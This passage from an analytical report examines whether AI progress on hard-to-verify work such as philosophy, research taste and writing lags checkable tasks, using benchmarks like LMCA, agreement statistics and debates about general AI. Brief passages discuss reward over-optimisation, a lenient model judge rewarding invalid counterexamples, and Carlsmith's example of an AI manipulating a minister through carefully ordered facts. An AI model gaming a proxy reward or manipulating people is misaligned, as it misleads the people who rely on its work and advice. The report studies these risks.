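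The researcher Emery Cooper rated all but 16 of the objections, so a high score largely means agreeing with her. To test whether others share her standards, Cooper and colleagues had four to six people rate about 50 objections independently and then discuss them for seven or eight hours. People agreed with one another much more than models agreed with people. This is good evidence that the ratings reflect more than one person's taste, although the raters all used the same detailed rubric, and a philosopher from another tradition might reject parts of it.

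### The trend in conceptual reasoning

Cooper and colleagues combine LMCA with two other benchmarks in a Conceptual Reasoning Index, of which LMCA makes up 60%. Another 20% comes from ACCoRD, which checks whether a model's opinions are consistent. A model fails if it gives a 30% chance that a new law will pass and a 40% chance that the law will pass and reduce crime, since the second outcome requires the first. The last 20% comes from DTBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about decision theory, such as what an agent should do when it faces a copy of itself.

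The estimated ceiling for the whole index is 0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100, or 91. In August 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6, with a margin of error of 2.1. Scores had risen in roughly a straight line since late 2024, with no sign of flattening.

That trend is weaker evidence about open-ended tasks than it looks, because a program can check the results of two of the three benchmarks, by marking multiple-choice answers in one and finding inconsistent probabilities in the other. A model can also be perfectly consistent and still have foolish opinions. Claude Fable 5 already answers 98% of the DTBench questions correctly, so further gains on DTBench can raise the index only slightly. LMCA is the most relevant benchmark here, and the best models are still well below the maximum score on it.

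Cooper and colleagues loosely estimate that LMCA scores will start to level off near the ceiling in about August 2027. In *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress*, Todd (2026) extends the trend since 2023 and expects models to match human experts in the first half of 2028. Both forecasts assume that the trend stays linear as scores approach the ceiling, where the remaining disagreements may be the hardest to resolve.

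*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* reports that models with greater general ability scored higher at rating these arguments but that, unlike in mathematics, letting a model reason at length before answering did not usually help. Reasoning at length on a checkable task lets a model find a mistake and start again, but a model rating an objection to a theory of ethics may have no comparable way to discover that its first impression was wrong. LMCA scores have still kept rising, so better judgement must have come partly from other improvements in the models.

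LMCA also covers only part of philosophical work, because the model doesn't choose the question, write the position or think of the objection. Cooper and colleagues can test whether a model writes good objections by having a second model rate them, with expert ratings of similar objections as examples. They say this works fairly well, but don't yet include the test in the index.

### When experts disagree about the marks

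Philosophers often test a definition by looking for counterexamples. If someone defines a lie as a false statement, a critic can point to an honest mistake, and the definition then needs a repair. *The Counterexample Game* (2026) had language models do this kind of work and asked five people and Claude Opus 4.5 to judge whether 60 of the counterexamples were valid. The people accepted 32% on average and Opus accepted 60%. The published figures are enough to reconstruct all 300 comparisons between a person's verdict and Opus's:

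| | Opus accepted | Opus rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Person accepted | 84 | 12 |
| Person rejected | 96 | 108 |

The two verdicts agree in 192 of 300 cases, or 64%. Some of that agreement would happen by chance. If the person and Opus accepted counterexamples independently at their usual rates, they would agree 0.32 × 0.60 + 0.68 × 0.40 = 46.4% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

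κ = (0.64 − 0.464) / (1 − 0.464) = 0.33

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa ranged from 0.10 to 0.38 between pairs of people in the study, so Opus agreed with people about as well as they agreed with one another.

However, Opus was much more lenient. The human judge rejected more than half of the counterexamples that Opus accepted. Using Opus's verdicts as a reward would train a model to produce many counterexamples that most people reject, even though Opus's kappa is fairly typical for a judge. The correlation that LMCA uses would not show this leniency either.

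The low agreement between people is a more basic problem. LMCA's raters had a detailed rubric and discussed large disagreements, while the people judging counterexamples often disagreed about whether one worked at all. If a model's verdicts differ from theirs, either the model or the people may have poor judgement. A better model would therefore not necessarily score higher, and flat scores on such a test would be weak evidence that models had stopped improving.

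### Research comments and research taste

Redwood Research's RedwoodBench is closer to ordinary research work. Models comment on research notes about AI alignment, as a colleague might, and people grade the comments. Todd reports steady progress similar to that on LMCA. This is a broader test than rating somebody else's objection, because the model has to find the problem as well as judge it. The grades still depend on what a particular group of researchers finds useful.

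Todd also cites a benchmark of research taste, meaning the ability to choose good problems and experiments and to interpret the results. A model receives a goal, such as adapting another model to a task, and designs experiments to find out how. A model with better taste gets the same result with less computing power. Suppose one model tries 40 training settings, while another runs three well-chosen trials and guesses from them which kind of data is missing. If both achieve the same result and every trial uses the same amount of computing power, the second model has used less than a tenth as much as the first.

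Performance on this benchmark began to improve faster around the start of 2026. This is strong evidence against the idea that no objective can capture taste, since the benchmark measures one part of it as an amount of computing. But the benchmark sets the goal, and a researcher's hardest choice is often which goal to pursue. METR's test of evaluation design leaves more of that choice to the model, and models do much worse on it.

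### Writing and professional work

On Text Arena, a public website, people compare creative writing by different AI models. Todd reports steady improvement among the best models, apart from a brief setback with Claude Opus 4.8. The comparisons show that readers prefer newer models' writing to that of older ones, but they don't show how far models are from the best human writers, because no human writing is included.

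In a *New York Times* quiz in 2026, readers preferred AI-generated text to writing by authors such as Cormac McCarthy and Ursula Le Guin more than half the time. This is weaker evidence of the quality of AI writing than it sounds, because a style that pleases readers in a quiz can be tiresome over 300 pages, and critics value McCarthy partly for a style that many people don't enjoy. Averaging readers' preferences also hides any disagreement between them, as it did with the three raters of wedding speeches.

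Todd also cites sales as evidence. He writes that in 2026 about 20% of books were more than a quarter AI-generated, and that these books earned about 10% of revenue. If so, the average book in this group earned about 44% as much as the average book outside it, up from almost nothing in 2023. But revenue also depends on price, advertising and subject, and a person may have written up to three-quarters of such a book.

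Law provides a better measure because expert standards are clearer. On Harvey LAB, a benchmark of realistic legal tasks, GPT-5.4 completed none in March 2026, while GPT-6.2 completed about 16% in November. Todd treats this as progress on work that used to seem a matter of expert judgement. The improvement could also mean that lawyers have found ways to write down more of what makes legal work acceptable, which would make it easier to check.

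### Whether the gap will close

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan wrote in November 2026 of a "growing chasm" between how AI performs on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones, though they still expect its capabilities to improve quickly. Toby Ord had taken a stronger position in June: he expected progress on hard-to-verify tasks to plateau at a lower level. Both views could be right without an expressibility limit, since over-optimising for a judge's scores could also cause a plateau.

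Dwarkesh Patel, also writing in June, emphasised whether a model can easily repeat a task many times. Tasks that are easy to check are often easy to repeat, but some tasks are only one or the other. Anyone can check whether a new restaurant made money, but the answer takes years and nobody can open the same restaurant a thousand times. A wedding speech has no answer key, yet a model can write a thousand speeches in an hour and a reward model can score them all. If repetition matters most, models should improve faster at writing wedding speeches than at planning restaurants.

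Cooper and colleagues quote an earlier METR report that fits Patel's view. It found agents "exceptionally strong" on problems where progress is easy to verify and many approaches can be tried with little effort. Because those problems have both properties, we can't tell from this finding which matters more. A fairer test would compare tasks that have only one of the properties with tasks that have only the other.

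Todd thinks the critics confuse being worse at something with not improving quickly. By his estimate, AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are harder to verify. He gives three reasons to expect it to catch up:

- Verifiability is a matter of degree, so the usual training methods still work on these tasks but take longer.
- Skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to others.
- AI may discover more efficient ways to learn, and whether a learning method is more efficient is itself fairly easy to check.

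The first reason is sound for many tasks, including the medical conversations that researchers scored with rubrics. It is less convincing when each result takes years, as with a school reform. LMCA gives the second some support, but his opponents dispute how much carries over, and METR's results suggest that it is not yet enough for designing evaluations. The third is so far a forecast about methods that nobody has found. If it proved right, it would answer Patel, since a system that could learn from a few attempts would not need thousands.

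Todd also concedes that AI's research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average, though probably still fast. His view is therefore closer to that of Kapoor and his co-authors than the titles and slogans suggest. They could all accept that the gap is widening on some tasks while AI improves on nearly all of them.

### What happens on real work

OpenAI reported in November that its models do worse on tasks its own employees assign than on the easier, more verifiable tasks in METR's original suite. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared internal data like this with extrapolations from METR's chart. Faisal reports that, at a success rate of 80%, Naam found horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google. The extrapolations were roughly nine hours and six hours, or 33 and 41 times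 longer.

The gap Naam identifies is a factor of 33, or about five doublings. If horizons double every 3.6 months, five doublings take 18 months, which is about the delay that Todd describes. Naam presents the gap as a serious failure of the chart, and it is one for anyone planning to hand over a day's work to AI.

Whether the delay is constant matters more than its size. Naam finds that from June to October OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations predicted, which would mean that the delay is getting longer. However, four months is a short record, and employees may have given the models harder tasks as they came to trust them. The gap also doesn't directly measure how models handle tasks without an answer key, because many of these tasks involve code that somebody can test, and their difficulty may come from unclear instructions or missing information.

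### A lower level, a slower rate or a plateau

The evidence that models perform worse on open-ended tasks is strong, since METR's design task, LMCA and OpenAI's internal data all support this. It is much harder to tell whether models are also improving more slowly on these tasks, or will stop improving.

Part of the difficulty is that the gap between checkable and open-ended work can look constant or growing, depending on the scale. Suppose a model can do 40 hours of checkable work and its horizon grows tenfold each year. If open-ended work is two years behind, its horizon is 100 times shorter, or 24 minutes. A year later the horizons are 400 hours and four hours. The difference has grown from about 40 hours to 396, although the delay is still two years and the ratio is still 100.

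*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that nobody has a scale on which each extra unit always means the same improvement in ability, as each extra degree means the same rise in temperature. Even METR's scale has this problem. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results from 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Raising an AI's score from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

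All-or-nothing marking can also hide progress. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* points out that a researcher may see no progress if every model's research ideas fall short of what she would accept, even while each generation gets closer. Suppose the quality of a model's ideas follows a bell curve, and the average idea is three standard deviations below what she would accept. About 1 idea in 740 is then good enough. If each new model raises the average by one standard deviation, the proportion rises to 2%, then 16%, then 50%. A researcher who looked at 20 ideas from each model would probably find none she could use from the first two models, and then several from the third.

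METR found that none of the AI-designed evaluations was useful, a result that is therefore compatible with either rapid progress or none. The change in grades from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" is more informative, because these grades distinguish bad designs from nearly good ones. The change suggests improvement over the past year, but a few verbal grades can't establish the rate of improvement. METR's Matt Putz told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify".

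A plateau has not yet appeared on LMCA, the best-documented of these tests. That counts against the claim that models have already stopped improving at judging arguments, but Ord's forecast is about the future. An invented example shows how long it could take to test. Suppose models score 80 out of 100 on checkable tasks and gain 10 points a year, and they score 60 on open-ended tasks. Three possible futures for the open-ended score are:

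| | Now | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A constant two-year delay | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 |
| Half the rate of progress | 60 | 65 | 70 | 75 |
| A plateau at 70, with half the remaining gap closed each year | 60 | 65 | 67.5 | 68.75 |

After one year, a constant delay can be distinguished from the other two possibilities, but slower progress and a plateau look identical. After two years, those two differ by 2.5 points, which is little more than the margin of error on the Conceptual Reasoning Index. A clear difference would take about three years to appear. LMCA may stop being useful before then, because errors in the human ratings will make its scores flatten near 85 even if models keep improving.

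The evidence that progress is slower on open-ended tasks is weak. Epoch AI warned that the recent acceleration, which it found mainly in programming and mathematics, may not extend to tasks whose answers are harder to verify. The index of conceptual reasoning has risen at a steady rate over much of the same period, but progress on the research taste benchmark did speed up. These measures use different scales and start at different times, so comparing their trends doesn't show which ability is improving faster.

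## What would count as evidence, and what each answer implies for general AI

Better measures could establish how quickly models are improving at open-ended work, but they can't easily establish whether some problems have no objective, because any test that produces a score also supplies an objective.

### The scoring dilemma

Suppose a language model and some experienced school inspectors both advise head teachers. A panel of teachers marks the advice out of ten without knowing who wrote it, and the model gets the higher marks. A critic who believes in an expressibility limit can reply:

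1. To show that a model handles an open-ended problem well, somebody has to mark its answers.
2. The marks rank the answers, so they could serve as an objective.
3. A problem with an objective is not one of the problems the critics have in mind.
4. So the model's success is not evidence against an expressibility limit.

If this reasoning is right, no benchmark can either refute or support the limit. If the model had received low marks, the critic could not have blamed the lack of an objective, because the marks would have supplied one. For the same reason, METR's low grades for AI-designed evaluations are not evidence of an expressibility limit.

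The reply also shortens the critic's list of examples. If careful judges agree on how to rank the answers to some kind of question, she has to remove that kind of question from the list. This eventually leaves only questions whose answers nobody can rank, and nobody can show that people answer those better than machines do. She would then have to explain what people achieve on such questions that a general AI would lack.

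She could reject step 3 instead, because marks don't always capture how good an answer is. Teachers who have to give a number may give two plans 7 out of 10 without thinking the plans are equally good. This is a reasonable defence, but it makes the model's marks irrelevant whether they are high or low.

Benchmarks are more useful for testing premise 1, if it means that a model can master only tasks that have their own training objective. *How to test for artificial general intelligence* proposes a "Turing-AGI Test" in which judges set tasks without revealing them in advance. Scoring criteria that the judges devise after training can't have been the training objective. Success on a wide range of such tasks would add to the evidence that in-context learning provides against premise 1.

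### What each limit predicts

If a question has an expressibility limit, meaning its answers have no ranking, well-informed judges should continue to disagree about the answers, or decline to rank them, after sharing everything they know. Judges can rule out a tie by considering a small improvement to one answer, as in the example of the two careers. Agreement after discussion would be evidence against the limit for that kind of question. LMCA's raters provide some evidence of such agreement about objections to philosophical arguments.

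A specification limit predicts that training will raise a model's score on the proxy without a lasting improvement in the quality of its work. To test this, researchers could compare the reward model's scores with marks from experts who had nothing to do with the training. These invented figures show two possible results for four generations of a model:

| Generation | Reward model's score | Experts' marks with a specification limit | Experts' marks without one |
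|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 2 | 70 | 66 | 68 |
| 3 | 80 | 68 | 76 |
| 4 | 90 | 67 | 84 |

A single result like the one in the third column would show only that this reward model was inadequate. The same result with many reward models, rubrics and groups of raters would strengthen the case for a specification limit.

If deep learning has a performance limit, results on some class of problems will level off, whatever developers train on. This prediction can be tested only if somebody names the class, the level and a date, as in a forecast that no model will score above 80 on LMCA before 2030. Marcus gave no date for his wall, so no amount of progress could strictly refute it.

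### Experts who had no part in the training

Outside experts can check for over-optimisation because they may not share the tastes a model has learned to satisfy. But they may share some of the original raters' biases, such as a preference for long answers, in which case their marks will rise even if the answers are no better.

Knowing who wrote something can also affect an expert's judgement. Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026) argues that readers have reason to take an article by a respected colleague more seriously than AI-generated text. This is a sensible rule for a reader with limited time, but it would bias a comparison of the texts themselves. Hiding the authors' names helps only if the style doesn't reveal who or what wrote the text. In *AI for Philosophy*, Strohmaier (2026) describes reviewing a computer science paper whose endless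 semicolons and dashes made it clear to him that an AI had written it.

Time is another problem. An expert may need an hour to read an argument, while its hidden flaw takes the field years to find.

### Work whose value shows later

Researchers could wait ten years and see which ideas people still use. This would reduce the effect of surface appeal and give credit to original work that looked wrong at first. But ideas also last because their authors are famous or because a textbook happened to include them.

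The number of attempts matters too. Suppose AI systems publish 1,000 papers and 1% prove valuable, while people publish 20 and 20% prove valuable. The AI systems have produced ten valuable papers and the people four, but a paper by a person is 20 times as likely to be valuable. Which figure matters depends on whether somebody can find the ten valuable papers among the other 990.

The delay also means that a verdict in 2036 would apply to the models of 2026. Researchers could avoid the wait by training a model only on old text. For example, they could use text written no later than 1930, have the model predict which scientific work of the 1920s would turn out to matter, and compare its predictions with what happened. This would test the model's ability to recognise important work, though not its ability to produce any.

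### Questions that others take up

In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed*, Hassabis says AI can play Go at a world-champion level and asks whether a system could have invented the game. He considers the ability to form new scientific hypotheses a requirement for general AI. heise online's *Google DeepMind CEO* reports his view that solving a conjecture is not enough, and that AI must also come up with groundbreaking ones.

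A test of this ability could mix questions from models with questions from people, hide their origin, and record which ones researchers choose to work on. It would control for the help models get when people frame a problem for them. That help is still substantial. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) notes that, in recent AI results in mathematics and physics, human researchers still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies.

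However, researchers may take up a question because it is fashionable or easy, and AI agents could take up one another's questions in enormous numbers. The test should also count a system's bad questions as well as its successes, because counting only successes would favour a system that guessed wildly. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) describes discoveries as lying on a small frontier of conjectures, with a vast expanse of falsehoods beyond it, and argues that even this frontier does not fully separate discoveries from hallucinations.

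### A model that knows nothing after 1911

Hassabis has proposed the more dramatic test of training a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity, Einstein's 1915 theory of gravity (Kanchwala, 2026, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*). Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* quotes him as saying that if this is possible, "that would be AGI".

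The early cutoff is meant to stop the model from answering from memory. Any leading model can explain general relativity today, and disguising the problem doesn't reliably prevent it from recognising the answer. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) gave a 20-billion-parameter model pairs of scientific explanations and asked which one reinterpreted the existing theory. Three of the five cases came from the history of science and two were invented. The model chose correctly 87% of the time when the variables had their usual names and 48% when they had new ones, where guessing would give 50%. Even with new names, it got the case about Einstein's special relativity right every time, because the formula is recognisable whatever the variables are called. Without that case, its accuracy with the new names was 35%.

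Memory may not explain the whole drop. Accuracy also fell on the invented cases, from 83% to 25%, although they had no history for the model to remember. Meaningful names may make a problem easier to reason about.

A strict cutoff date on training data is hard to enforce. For *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 7.24 billion parameters on English text from 1700 to 1913. They had to remove library stamps, web addresses and modern editors' credits from the scanned books. Teaching such a model to answer questions creates another leak, because the usual examples come from people or models with later knowledge. Luo and colleagues therefore took the answers from old documents. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a larger model, trained on text from before 1931, that could still name the US president in 1936. A similar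 leak about physics could produce a false success.

A model with a 1911 cutoff could also fail because its training data contained too little science. Royal Society papers made up only 0.13% of the 54 billion tokens that Luo and colleagues collected, although some of the books also covered science. Their collection left out German text, which included much of the physics that Einstein relied on. Their model scored 43.3% on easy school science questions, while a smaller modern model scored 77.4%. A model that does this poorly on school science would be unlikely to derive general relativity, whatever the limits of optimisation.

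The training text would include Einstein's 1907 proposal that gravity and acceleration have equivalent effects, and the wording of the task could give away more of the answer. If the testers asked for a theory of gravity compatible with special relativity, they would be supplying the question that Einstein chose for himself. If they asked only for an important advance in physics, they would have to judge whether the response was one.

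Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, expects language models to fail. He distinguishes abduction, which proposes a new explanation, from induction, which finds general rules from many observations, and deduction, which works out what follows from a rule. He accepts that a current model could plausibly derive general relativity from Einstein's assumptions, but argues that it is "structurally incapable" of the leap to those assumptions. He thinks physically realistic simulations, learned from images and actions as well as text, might help. Testers could check whether the leap is the obstacle by running the experiment twice, once with Einstein's assumptions supplied and once without.

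*LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) says the hard part is deciding when to give up a theory's rules, since scientists can often explain a small discrepancy by adding a correction. For example, Mercury's orbit didn't quite fit Newton's theory, and some nineteenth-century astronomers suggested that an unseen planet was disturbing it. General relativity later explained the orbit without one. *The Industrialization of Research* (2026) considers a version of the test with a 1905 cutoff, and sets out the objection that language models recombine existing ideas, whereas special relativity required physicists to abandon some.

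A clean success would be strong evidence against these claims about language models. It would not refute an expressibility limit, because physicists can check general relativity against Mercury's orbit and other measurements, so a critic could classify the discovery as a very hard checkable task. Failure would be much weaker evidence for the claims, since almost every physicist alive in 1911 would also have failed.

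### When standards change

People who deny that AI can do philosophy, or any other open-ended task, often face the accusation that they change the standard whenever a model meets it. Meng, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Can Intelligent User Interfaces Engage in Philosophical Discussions?*, recorded how such standards changed. From 2023 to 2025 they interviewed 16 philosophers and philosophy students, a few of whom dropped out along the way. Each year the participants wrote questions that they thought would best distinguish people from AI. A model answered all the questions, and eleven philosophers with doctorates answered one each. The participants then marked the answers out of five without knowing who had written them, using a rubric they had designed themselves:

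| Year | Model | Model's average | Philosophers' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-3.5 | 2.85 | 3.45 |
| 2024 | GPT-4 | 3.75 | 3.82 |
| 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 4.35 | 3.91 |

By 2025 the model was ahead on all six parts of the rubric, including depth (4.1 to 3.7) and originality (3.8 to 3.6). Yet the participants became more convinced that AI could not really do philosophy. One said that true depth lies in questioning what seems self-evident, whereas AI always works within a given framework. Another said that AI has no life in the world and therefore "no real philosophical problems".

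The published version of the study appeared in 2026. In *A Failure of Expectation Calibration*, Weinberg (2026) quotes its finding that participants "sharpened the boundaries" of genuinely philosophical thinking as they came to recognise AI's competence. He says this could be defensive goalpost-moving. The researchers suggest instead that AI prompted the participants to think harder about what matters in philosophy. Weinberg suspects that both explanations are partly right.

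The scores give some support to each interpretation. Under the participants' own rubric, an answer could earn the top mark for depth by challenging the foundations of the question, so they could have marked the model down for accepting the question's premises. But the model's lead was smallest on originality, at 0.2 points, and largest on coherence, at 0.7, which roughly matches what they said about its strengths. The experiment was also small, and the preprint doesn't report whether the differences could be due to chance. Single answers can't show how a writer responds to an objection. One participant had challenged a model's argument about free will and found that the model repeated itself or brought in an irrelevant theory.

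It can be reasonable to change a standard. Many people once thought that playing chess well required general intelligence, and chess programs showed that it didn't. A fair new standard should apply to people as well, and its supporters should say in advance what would meet it. The standard "questions its premises" can meet both conditions, because an examiner could put a false premise in half the questions and see who noticed.

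Requiring the thinker to have lived a human life is different, because it concerns how the work came about rather than how good it is. Kaufman (2026) disputes that the point of philosophy is to accumulate truths regardless of how they are reached. He may be right that philosophy is valuable as something people do, just as people still enjoy playing chess, but that would not prevent a machine from producing better arguments than people do.

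### Different definitions of general AI

The consequences of a limit depend on what "general AI" means. Hassabis means a system that has the full range of human cognitive abilities and performs consistently across all of them. In October 2026 he expected this within two to three years. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with him, uses "minimal AGI" for an artificial agent that can do the kinds of cognitive work people typically can. He distinguishes this from full AGI, which would also cover exceptional achievements such as new theories in physics.

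A model could prove theorems better than any mathematician and advise people about as well as an ordinary adult, yet never produce a scientific question worth pursuing. It might count as minimal AGI, since most adults never produce one either, but it would fail Hassabis's definition even if its average score across all tasks were far above any person's.

A specification limit could therefore allow minimal AGI but rule out Hassabis's version. Developers who can't define good advice could still train a model on the judgement of ordinary people, which might be enough to reach an ordinary standard. Matching the best advisers would be harder if nobody could reliably identify their best advice. A plateau above the level of a typical adult but below that of the best people would have the same effect.

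An expressibility limit would be a more serious obstacle if premise 1 were also true. Ordinary people interpret stories and weigh conflicting duties all the time, so even minimal AGI would then be out of reach. If premise 1 is false, the limit would not settle whether AGI is achievable under either definition.

### Systems that are much better at checkable work

Kapoor and his co-authors expect the gap between checkable and open-ended work to matter, while Todd expects AI to catch up. Even a temporary gap would affect how people use AI. Suppose judgement takes up 20% of the time on a research project, and AI makes everything else 100 times faster. The project then takes 0.2 + 0.8/100, or 0.208, of the original time, which makes it about 4.8 times faster. Even infinitely fast AI would make it only five times faster. People would spend nearly all their time choosing goals and deciding which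 results to trust, and having more results could slow that work down.

They might also face questions that they can't answer. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026) that philosophy helps people extend familiar concepts to unfamiliar cases. He argues that advanced AI systems will have to do this constantly. One of his main examples is manipulation. If an AI could predict exactly which true facts, in which order, would change a minister's mind, people might disagree about whether presenting them in that order was honest advice or manipulation. If the AI's methods were subtler, people might not understand them well enough to judge.

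Carlsmith divides the problem into capability and disposition. An AI must be able to do the kind of philosophy that people would endorse on reflection, and it must actually do it. He expects capability to come eventually with general progress, which is the opposite of what the critics of optimisation would predict. He is more worried about disposition, because developers have to train it and have very little to check philosophical answers against. They can compare old forecasts with what happened, but there is no such feedback in ethics, and even a consensus among philosophers may be wrong.

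Carlsmith also doubts that every concept has one correct extension, and accepts that different people might endorse different ones. In this report's terms, developers would face a specification limit and perhaps an expressibility limit too. But he doesn't think developers have to solve philosophy before they can build safe AI. An AI's concept of honesty only has to work in the situations the AI meets, and almost everyone would consider it wrong for the AI to kill people or lie about its motives. In many less urgent cases, the AI could ask people before acting.

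One reader of *Building AIs that do human like philosophy* on the forum LessWrong worries about AI systems that surpass people in most areas but lag behind in philosophy. The reader thinks it would probably be too late to stop by then, unless the systems recognised their weakness and what it implied. AI that is much better at checkable work than at judgement could therefore be more dangerous than AI that is mediocre at everything.

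### Philosophy done by machines

Strohmaier is more hopeful and expects AI systems to drive a significant portion of philosophical research. He says there is still no well-documented case of one solving a philosophical problem. His main reason for optimism is that philosophical questions depend on one another. A problem about what exists may depend on the meaning of a word, on what people can know, or on physics. AI agents could search all these debates at once, formalise published theories, and look for counterexamples.

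He finds decision theory and formal epistemology, the mathematical study of belief and evidence, among the most promising areas, where a computer can check much of the work. Elsewhere, he expects AI to help establish which positions can form a stable and rational whole. This doesn't require every question to have a single best answer. More computing power would let AI explore more combinations of positions, so philosophy would depend on capital as well as clever people.

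Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* offers another reason for optimism: philosophy needs no physical experiments, so it could proceed quickly. Carlsmith worries about the lack of experiments, because none will reveal when an argument has gone wrong. Both can be right, since a system could produce philosophy quickly even if no one could tell how much of it was good.

*Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us* (Clay, 2026) describes Pensatura, a system Clay is developing with Caleb Ontiveros for this purpose. It records arguments and the objections to them, and uses the proof-checker Lean to check the arguments it can formalise. The prototype uses about 2 billion tokens a day. Clay asks philosophers to help him work out when the system's philosophy would count as a success. If philosophers with different views agreed on conditions for success, and later judged work that met them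 to be good, a specification limit would look less likely.

### If AI research finds another method

AI systems may also help to replace the methods that produced them, and, as Todd argues, it is fairly easy to check whether a new method learns more efficiently. So even if the critics are right that deep learning won't reach general AI by itself, this may matter little in practice if deep learning discovers a method that will. An expressibility limit would apply to the new method only if it also worked by optimising an objective.

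But somebody would still have to recognise the better method. Suppose two methods reach the same loss at the same cost, and one produces models that give much better advice. Researchers can't identify that method from the loss, so someone has to judge the advice. If the judges are poor, researchers may choose the wrong method and build on it.

Developers could learn a lot by using only checkable measures to choose new methods, then asking outside experts to mark the resulting models' open-ended work. If the marks kept rising, developers could improve a model's judgement without specifying what good judgement is. If the marks stayed flat while the checkable scores rose, automated research would be widening the gap between checkable and open-ended performance, and a specification limit would be a serious obstacle to general AI in Hassabis's sense.
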